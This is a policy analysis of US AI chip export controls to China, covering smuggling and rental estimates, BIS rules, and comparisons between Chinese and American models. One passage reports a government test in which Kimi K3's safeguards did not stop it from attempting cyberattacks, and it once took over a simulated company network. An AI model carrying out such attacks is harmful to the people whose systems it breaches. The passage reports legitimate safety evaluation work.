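Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e. About half of the H100e gap comes from the higher chip count, and the rest from different assumptions about which chips the smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch AI's mix is probably more accurate, because the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both describe Blackwells reaching China.

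The rough agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weak evidence that the number of chips is right, because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI took the vendor numbers and volumes for the resale half of its estimate from CNAS. All three relied on the same few press investigations, and Grunewald, Fist and the ChinaTalk analyst commented on Epoch AI's work before publication.

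If the average vendor sold half as many chips as CNAS assumed, CNAS's and ChinaTalk's estimates would fall by nearly half, and Epoch AI's would fall by about a quarter on the 60/40 split. Only the diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate doesn't use CNAS's assumptions about vendors. Its median of 530,000 H100e is not far above ChinaTalk's 452,000, which modestly supports a total in the hundreds of thousands, but that median depends on the guess about detection.

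### What customs records add

Epoch AI checked for smuggling by comparing customs records, a method that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling could produce such a gap. A Chinese importer has little reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs, but an exporter in Malaysia may want to conceal their destination. If the whole $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers at $40,000 per chip, it would amount to 80,000 chips, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years. An analyst could not add those chips to the total, because some may belong to cases already on the list.

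The gap also has several possible innocent explanations:

- Customs authorities usually record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by their next known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a Hong Kong distributor that resells them on the mainland, China records imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia records exports to Hong Kong.
- The two countries may file the same servers under different codes, as the United States and Taiwan apparently did in July 2025.
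- Malaysia may not count goods that only pass through its free-trade zones.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not. This usually adds only a few per cent.

The first two explanations could account for most of the gap without any smuggling. An analyst could test them by including Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and comparing a wider set of product codes. The gap could also understate smuggling, because it would miss chips that smugglers declared as another product at both export and import.

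### Bills, enforcement and a better count

The best-known estimates came too late to have prompted the first bills against chip smuggling. In April 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. A month later, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. CNAS published its estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in June. Grunewald and Fist cited the whistleblower bill in support of their own recommendations, so the recorded influence there runs from Congress to the researchers. CNAS's 2023 forecast was already public and may have helped the sponsors make their case, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

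Grunewald and Fist used their estimate mainly to argue for more enforcement money. The White House had already requested $313 million for BIS for 2026, up from $191 million. They calculated that the increase would pay for itself if it led to civil penalties for 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, or 1.5% of their estimate for 2024.

The US government reports its enforcement in counts of cases rather than estimates of the whole trade. In November 2026, the Department of Justice said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips under the Trump administration. It credited the Megaspeed investigation to the Commerce Department's monitoring and did not mention any outside estimate. Case counts measure prosecutors' activity, so they would rise if investigators worked harder, even if smuggling fell.

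Random inspections could provide a more direct measurement. In 2023, CNAS proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips and check a random sample, with the number of inspections given by:

inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ all chips)

Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 of a million registered chips, or 1%. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being where it should be, and the chance that 229 randomly chosen chips are all in place is 10%. So if inspectors check 229 chips and find them all, BIS can be 90% confident that fewer than 10,000 are missing. Repeating the test every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, or about 5,000 if there were 10 million chips abroad.

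CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost $10 million to $12 million a year and suggested that owners could send most chips to a nearby US office. Inspectors would have to match each chip to its registered number, since seeing a full rack of servers proves little. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that Sun helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

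## How much compute do Chinese firms rent abroad?

Chinese firms can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time on machines in other countries. Two public estimates of the amount rented are about 670,000 and 1 million H100e, comparable to the estimates for smuggled chips. Both are rough because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese firms. Renting was generally lawful until BIS restricted it in November 2026.

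### Why export controls missed rented chips

BIS has long treated shipping hardware abroad, or letting someone abroad download software, as an export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS did not consider it an export when a foreign customer used software on an American server but couldn't download it. BIS took a similar view of computing power in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing.

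If a Malaysian company buys 10,000 B200s and rents them to a Chinese developer, the developer can send its data and code over the internet, train a model on the chips, and download the finished weights. Because the chips do not move and their owner is not Chinese, no step in this arrangement would ordinarily have needed a US licence before November 2026.

Most counts of China's compute omit chips rented this way. Customs records show the chips going from Taiwan to Malaysia, and an ownership dataset lists them under the Malaysian company. An analyst who adds rented chips to China's total should also subtract them from the total for the owner's country. Epoch AI's shares for the end of 2025 put the United States at about 15 million H100e and China at about 1 million. If Chinese firms were renting 1 million H100e of the American total, the ratio by use would be 14 million to 2 million, or seven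 to one instead of fifteen to one.

### The 9 million H100e on the rental market

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) tried to set upper and lower limits on the amount. The upper limit starts with Epoch AI's estimates for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
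| Remove chips that cloud companies set aside for leading US AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's "Other" customers, whom Epoch AI does not list separately | 9 million |

The 9 million figure covers the whole rental market, including every chip that a bank, a university or an American start-up might rent. Chinese firms could use all of it only if those customers used none. King treats the figure as a ceiling and considers it far above anything reported. It may be too high even as a ceiling, because companies like Google run their own products on the kinds of chips they rent out.

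King's lower figure, 670,000 H100e, would be about 7% of that market. ChinaTalk's central estimate of about 1 million would be 11%, and its 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million would be 7% to 20%.

### What Chinese firms are known to rent

The 670,000 comes from rentals that journalists have uncovered. King calls it a lower bound but also says the true number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. Those claims are hard to reconcile, because reporters are unlikely to have found every deal and their total should therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because some reports may describe capacity that a customer has reserved but can't yet use.

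In one of the better documented deals, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 34,000 H100e, or roughly a twentieth of King's lower figure. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

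Estimates of the total can vary greatly depending on whether analysts count large clusters at their planned size or include only the chips already running. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and the two companies' biggest cluster, in Southeast Asia, may eventually reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents. That is roughly 625,000 H100e, nearly as much as King's entire lower figure.

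King writes that rental could already be raising China's compute by more than 60%. With 670,000 H100e rented, this implies that China has about 1.1 million H100e of its own, close to the count of legal purchases and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's total without rentals is 1.8 million H100e, because it also includes smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. The same rentals would add 37% to that total.

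Chips that Chinese firms own abroad are neither rented nor in China, so they could be missing from estimates of both rented compute and chips in China. A single unnamed industry source, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), guessed that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of these chips in the year when it was unclear whether sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence. If there were 200,000 and all were B200s, they would come to about 455,000 H100e, as much as ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling.

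### What would narrow the figure?

The most useful evidence would be cloud companies' billing records that list the type of chip, the hours used and the customer's ultimate parent company. King knows of no provider that shares its total for Chinese customers with the public or the US government.

Revenue alone would help less. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per chip, or $1.83 per chip-hour if it lasts five years and $3.04 if it lasts three. An analyst who knew only that Tencent was paying $240 million a year, and assumed a price of $3 per chip-hour, would infer about 9,100 chips instead of 15,000.

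The lists of remote users that BIS collects under the January 2026 rule provide some of the missing detail, but the rule covers H200-class chips bound for China, so the lists would contain little information about Blackwells in Malaysia.

ChinaTalk suggested inferring rentals from its estimate of demand. That estimate is 2.8 million H100e, and subtracting the 1.8 million that China owns leaves 1 million, which matches ChinaTalk's direct estimate of rentals. The match means little, because the range for demand is 1.9 million to 5.6 million, which would put rentals between 100,000 and 3.8 million. With the corrected demand figure of 1.4 million, the result is negative.

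### Washington's response up to May 2026

Officials knew about the practice long before anyone published an estimate of this kind. In the October 2023 rule, BIS cited open-source reports that Chinese firms were using foreign subsidiaries and overseas data centres. The rule shows that public reporting influenced BIS, though on the existence of the practice rather than its size. BIS then required licences for sales to the subsidiaries but did not restrict rental.

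The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which addresses compute rental, on 12 January 2026. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told the House that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes the bill's passage partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers that recent chip controls had made more visible.

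The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that existing controls could extend to remote access. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, this would require a finding that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill because it would secure BIS's authority over cloud compute, but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud providers to expect closer scrutiny of foreign customers and to document individual transactions. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that such legislation would probably also limit AI development in the United States.

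BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, but it dealt with purchases, not rentals. In it, BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator. They also noted that earlier that month the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had decided that BIS's announcement of non-enforcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. They expected the decision to have little practical effect, because the office can't force BIS to enforce anything.

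A Chinese company that could no longer buy chips for its Singapore subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean owner.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of that gap without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes a chip's shipment depend on who will use it, rather than declaring remote access to be an export. Because the rule works through exports and transfers abroad, it does not appear to cover a Chinese firm that rents chips inside the United States, though the House bill could.

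The rule's threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million TPP, or about 333 B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. The threshold also applies to the combined compute of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. If an operator rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of three sites, each site is below the threshold at 7.9 million TPP, but together they exceed it at 23.7 million if they are linked. A customer might still rent 300 B200s from each of fifty unconnected operators. It would then have as many chips as Tencent, but they would be hard to combine for one large training run, though useful for inference.

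Several provisions extend the rule beyond new sales:

- If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive, the owner or operator needs a licence.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Operators, exporters and foreign foundries must check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. ABC News reported that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users.

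BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption could be hard to police, because a customer may be able to run a recommender and a language model on the same chips.

The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. That exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

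No public estimate is known to have shaped any of this. BIS cites no figures or studies on rented compute in its opening explanation of the rule. It argues that large amounts of computing power could help adversaries develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) also noted the lack of a figure. Officials may have read King's estimate, which had been public for six months, but only the timing connects it to the rule.

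Politics probably affected the timing more. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. In *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, former Commerce official Kate Koren said the revelations had undermined the argument for selling chips to China. But Wiley Rein called the rule "long-awaited", which suggests work on it began before the scandal.

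### Should the United States allow rental?

Part of the case for allowing rental is commercial. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power on five- to seven-year contracts. If those customers have to leave, the data centers' owners will need to find others.

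Rental also leaves the chips under the control of the provider, which knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access, whereas nobody can recall a chip already shipped to China. This control is more effective over inference than over training. A company that loses access can no longer serve its users from those chips, but a customer that has already downloaded the weights of a model it trained keeps the model. The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on one ordinary drive.

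The US government also gains little from what providers see if they don't report it. Many providers are not American, and the government can't simply order Tencent's Japanese supplier to end the contract, though it can threaten to withhold the supplier's next chips.

Opponents point out that Chinese firms can rent better hardware than they can buy. King notes that the United States bars the sale of Blackwells to China and reportedly caps H200 licences at 75,000 chips per customer, but set no limit on renting either chip before November. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

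Chinese firms that can't rent Nvidia chips may buy more from Huawei, which would help Huawei improve its products. But memory is in short supply, so Huawei could not quickly replace a million H100e. BIS will review applications for large rentals case by case, so it could allow some rentals to continue and demand customer records that outside researchers lack in return.

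## Have the controls worked, in the judgment of outside analysts?

Most outside analysts think the controls have left China with less AI compute than it would otherwise have. They disagree about how much that has held back Chinese models. Those models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and by only weeks on one ranking in July 2026. Analysts also disagree about whether the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers by bringing them customers.

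### Four ways to judge the controls

| Test | What analysts can observe | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| China has less compute | Chip sales, imports and data centres | How many chips Chinese companies would have bought |
| Chinese models are weaker or later | Scores on common tests | How good the models would be with more chips |
| The Chinese military uses AI less | Tenders and purchases that investigators find | What the military would have done with open access |
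| Chinese chipmaking grows no faster | Output, yields and market shares | How much Beijing would have spent anyway |

A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Nvidia sells H20s to China, it adds to the country's compute but takes business from Huawei. A complete ban limits that compute but leaves the business to Huawei. A ban might also leave Chinese companies short of chips without affecting the military. A military laboratory that wanted 1,000 H100s would need only 0.05% of a national stock of 2 million H100e, and the government could give it priority.

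Estimates of how much the controls have cut China's compute depend as much on guesses about what it would have held without them as on observations of what it holds. If China holds 2 million of the world's 20 million H100e, for example, and Chinese companies would have held 15% of the total without the controls, or 3 million, the controls have cut China's compute by a third. If the companies would have held 25%, or 5 million, the cut is 60%. Nobody can check whether 15% or 25% is right, because the share depends on how much those companies would have spent and on whether Nvidia could have made more chips for them.

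The historian Chris Miller concluded in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the controls had slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese AI hardware out of other countries, but had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". The only example he found of Huawei's AI chips abroad was a plan to install 3,000 in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted.

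### A large gap in compute, with leaks

In July 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was telling audiences that "China is right behind us". Epoch AI answered that this was partly true of chip designs but not of the number of chips. In 2018, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one. By 2025, Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. But Epoch AI expected low output and poor software to keep China at a substantial disadvantage until at least 2030.

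Its evidence included 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, over 90% of them trained on Western hardware. This shows how much Chinese developers depended on American chips, and the controls get their force from that dependence. But the figure doesn't show that the controls reduced the supply, since many of the models came out before October 2022 and the developers of the later ones evidently still got the chips. The gap in total compute is better evidence. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

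Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS, accepted that the controls restricted supply but argued that smuggling "significantly undermines" them. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1% to 40%. In their comparison, the rest came from Nvidia's H20s, which the rules allowed, and Huawei's chips, some of which contained dies that TSMC should not have made for Huawei.

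Leaks therefore include both chips that reached China because enforcement failed and chips that BIS had not restricted. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips, gets around the controls through the cloud, and uses sophisticated smuggling networks. More inspectors would help only with the smuggling. To stop the lawful purchases and cloud access, BIS would have to change the rules, as it did for rentals in November 2026.

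### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Market shares partly support Huang's objection that the controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI put Nvidia's pre-control share of the Chinese market at 90%, and Huang said in May 2025 that it had fallen to 50%. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic companies will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

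Huang's 50% figure is hard to reconcile with sales in 2024, when Nvidia lawfully delivered about a million chips to China and Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910Bs. For Nvidia to have had only half the market, other Chinese suppliers would have had to sell about 800,000. Huang may have been describing the weeks after the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

A domestic share can also rise without any growth in domestic output. If Chinese companies buy 1 million H100e of foreign chips and 500,000 of domestic ones, the domestic share is 33%. If foreign purchases then fall to 500,000, the share rises to 50% with no increase in domestic output. Beijing caused some of the actual fall in foreign purchases in 2026. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, by mid-May Chinese companies had bought none of the H200s that Washington had approved, because Beijing objected.

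Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations, also thinks the controls have backfired. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) criticizes policymakers who call for tighter restrictions after each new report of evasion. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that the controls had limited China's access to equipment for next-generation chips, but that American firms had lost market share and, with it, revenue they need for research.

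Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, casts doubt on how much of China's effort is a response to the controls. It points out that Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, and that its competitor AMEC received a state investment in 2015. It also found that China had made the most progress in types of equipment that no export control covered. Chinese capacity for older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025.

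This comparison supports the view that controls slow China down. But the United States and its allies controlled the equipment that is hardest to make, so Chinese firms might have made less progress on it even without the controls.

Miller thinks that without the controls, the Chinese foundry SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In his account, SMIC would probably have bought more machines after the first, and Beijing would have paid for a rapid expansion.

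Every step in that account after 2019 is a judgment, though a reasonable one. Miller's description of the actual outcome also needs correcting. AI Frontiers puts Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, but later estimates are about four times as high. Even 800,000 chips is far fewer than a second TSMC could make.

Miller and Huang can both be right, because they are mostly discussing different controls. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while banning sales of ASML's machines limits how many chips Chinese factories can make. When Washington imposes both bans, Huawei has eager customers but cannot supply them all. If Washington banned only chip sales, the controls would be much more likely to build up a competitor.

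### Military use

BIS justified the controls chiefly by military risk, which is the outcome analysts are least able to measure. Castro mentions a report that found hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies had tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. A tender shows that a military buyer wanted chips, but not whether they arrived or how many more the buyer would have bought if sales had been legal.

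The military can also benefit from chips it never owns. A civilian company can train a model on a large cluster and publish the weights, and a military unit can then run the model on a few servers. In July 2026, the British and American government AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Its developer, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that in one of ten attempts it took over a small, weakly defended simulated company network from start to finish. To limit this kind of military use, the controls have to make Chinese civilian models less capable or delay them.

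### DeepSeek

The argument over models has centred on DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Both came close to the best American models. DeepSeek said that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which was a strikingly low cost.

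That sum covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s for about two months, and at $30,000 each those chips would have cost about $61 million.

The number of hours is believable. Epoch AI estimates V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the chip-seconds gives the average speed of each H800:

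3.4 × 10^24 ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600) = 339 trillion FLOP per second

That is 34% of the chip's 16-bit rating, towards the low end of the normal range for large runs. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's rated speed is twice as high, so it could finish in the time it reported without exceptional efficiency. V3's low total compute was more impressive. Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier.

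DeepSeek had many more chips than it used for V3. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the rest were H20s, the total was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, roughly an eighth of xAI's 200,000-chip Colossus. If the estimate is right about the H100s, they were probably smuggled or rented.

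Critics of the controls cited DeepSeek's V3 as proof that good engineers could match American models with second-rate chips and little money. Supporters cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service after releasing R1, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand.

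These arguments are compatible. DeepSeek built an excellent model with 2,048 chips, and with 20,000 it could probably have built a better one or served more customers. The case shows that a Chinese company came close to the leaders despite a shortage of chips, but not how much the shortage held it back.

V3 also doesn't test the rules that were in force when it came out. DeepSeek could lawfully buy H800s until October 2023, so V3 is evidence of what a company could do with the chips that the 2022 rule allowed.

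If a developer's computing needs grow as fast as world AI capacity, about 3.3 times a year, chips that met all of those needs in late 2023 would meet 30% of them a year later and 9% after two years. By that reasoning, the tighter rule of October 2023 should have begun to constrain Chinese developers in 2025 and 2026. But they kept adding H20s, smuggled chips and rented chips, so even models released in 2026 do not show what strict controls would do.

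### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models with an index that combines many tests into a single score. A Chinese model's gap is the time between the first American model to reach the same score and its own release. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April 2025, so DeepSeek was seven to eight months behind. The low end of V3.2's error range is 141.0, about the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, which would make the gap ten months. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14.

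The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

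probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results and converts each model's capability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

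DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly secret) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, secret) | 44% | 78% |
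| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't train for unpublished questions. Both are good reasons to trust its figure over DeepSeek's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and disputes CAISI's finding that the gap is widening, because independent measurements show it roughly constant. The dispute is about the trend; on the size of the gap in early 2026, CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's average of seven.

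Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 upset this picture. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June, so by this ranking K3 was no more than about six weeks behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps.

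The joint British and American test a week later found a much larger gap in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, the most serious stage was running code of the model's choice on the target. K3 never reached that stage, while the best models did in about 20 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and did not express the gap in months. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models' scores are for versions that the public can't use.

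A single number for the gap therefore hides large differences between skills. Still, most evidence suggests that the gap shrank in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Britain's institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These figures are only a rough guide to China's position, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

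A shorter delay doesn't always mean a smaller difference in ability, because a company four months behind has more to catch up on when the leading models are improving faster. The four-month delay Epoch AI reports corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

### Why the gap does not measure the effect of chips

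Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones, so lifting the controls might not eliminate American models' seven-month lead. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage of Chinese developers, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as to the controls. Many of them could not have afforded a cluster of 100,000 H100s even if Nvidia had been free to sell it.

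However, a shortage of chips can also cause a shortage of money, because a company with few chips can serve few customers and so earns less to spend on more chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. The controls may be responsible for part of this gap, but nobody has worked out how much.

The gap could equally understate the effect of the controls. Without them, the best Chinese companies might have matched or overtaken the American ones. Engineers who had to make do with less compute may also have found methods they would otherwise have missed, which would offset some of the damage.

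#### Does compute matter less than the controls assume?

Epoch AI's data include estimates of training compute for some models, and ranking them by estimated compute gives a different order than ranking them by the test scores.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
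| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

xAI used about 120 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only 2.3 points higher, and the error ranges overlap. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. But even if the figure for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, xAI would have used four times as much as Moonshot.

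Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the low figure for Kimi K2 Thinking does not show that compute is unimportant. Moonshot released it four months after Grok 4, so its engineers could learn from other developers' published work. A company with more chips can also try more ideas at once, an advantage that would not appear in the compute figure for any one model.

The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) makes a broader case against relying on compute. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain wealth and power more by using a new technology across the economy than by inventing it first. It also summarises three weaknesses of the controls: sorting countries into tiers divides the United States from its partners, China is developing its own chips, and developers can substitute better software for compute. It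 observes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

Ding's argument could also support restricting chips, because using AI throughout an economy takes a great deal of inference, and inference needs chips. AI Frontiers suggests that the controls have probably limited how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than how good the models are. However, it cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in badly run state-owned data centres. Some of the shortage at companies like DeepSeek may therefore result from how China distributes its chips. Miller also notes that specialised AI tools may need less compute than general ones, which would help China if specialised tools produce most of the economic value.

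Many analysts take a position between these. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China is sensible but that export restrictions are not enough on their own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise concludes that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

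SemiAnalysis's assessment of Chinese AI developers shows why confident forecasts warrant caution. A week before Moonshot released K3, the firm wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 did not quite reach the frontier, so it did not disprove the literal claim, but Moonshot, a start-up with roughly 300 employees, came much closer than the claim implied.

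#### Copying from American models

Another explanation for the small gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations described companies that send an American model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and train on the replies. He said they could skip a significant share of the training process this way at almost no cost. The American company has already paid for the compute behind those replies, and estimates of the Chinese model's compute do not include it.

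If this is how Chinese developers keep up, their models could be only slightly behind American ones despite a painful shortage of chips. They would also struggle to take the lead, since each advance would depend on an existing American model.

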